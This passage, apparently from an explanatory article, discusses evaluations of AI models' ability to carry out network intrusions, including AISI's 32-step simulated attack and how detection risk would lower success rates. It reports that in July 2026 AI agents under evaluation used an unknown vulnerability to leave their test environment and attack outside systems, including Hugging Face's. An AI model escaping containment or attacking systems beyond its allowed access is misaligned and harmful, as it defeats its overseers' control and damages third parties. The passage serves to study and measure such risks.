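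In this simulation, repeated attempts work as they do for exploits, because AISI can restart the network after a failure. At a success rate of six in ten, two attempts would give an 84% chance of at least one success. AISI's staff designed the 32 steps, so they can count exactly how many a model completed. The models also kept improving as AISI let them use more *tokens* (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), up to the limit of 100 million.

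The network had no active defenders and few of the security tools a company might use, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A risk of detection could make a large difference over 32 steps. If each step had a hypothetical 5% chance of exposing the attacker, only 19% of attacks would stay undetected to the end. Assuming that exposure is unrelated to the model's other difficulties, its success rate would fall from 6 in 10 to just over 1 in 10. At a 1% risk per step, 72% of attacks would stay undetected, and the model would still succeed just over 4 times in 10. AISI plans to test models on networks with monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack, which would help replace these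 hypothetical risks with measured ones.

A rehearsal is also limited by what the attacker knows about the target. A criminal's replica of a real company would contain many guesses, so success on it would show only that the plan works if those guesses are right. AISI's replica is itself the target, so a method that works there needs no further test.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment and attacked several outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Intrusions are therefore possible even without a good verifier.

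Heelan suggests watching site reliability engineering, the job of keeping a company's live computer systems running, for lawful evidence of how well agents handle such conditions. These engineers also have to find solutions in a real network where some mistakes, such as deleting the main database, can't be undone. If companies can sell agents that do this job with ordinary commercial models, the same models can probably carry out more of an intrusion. In January 2026, Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated the job.
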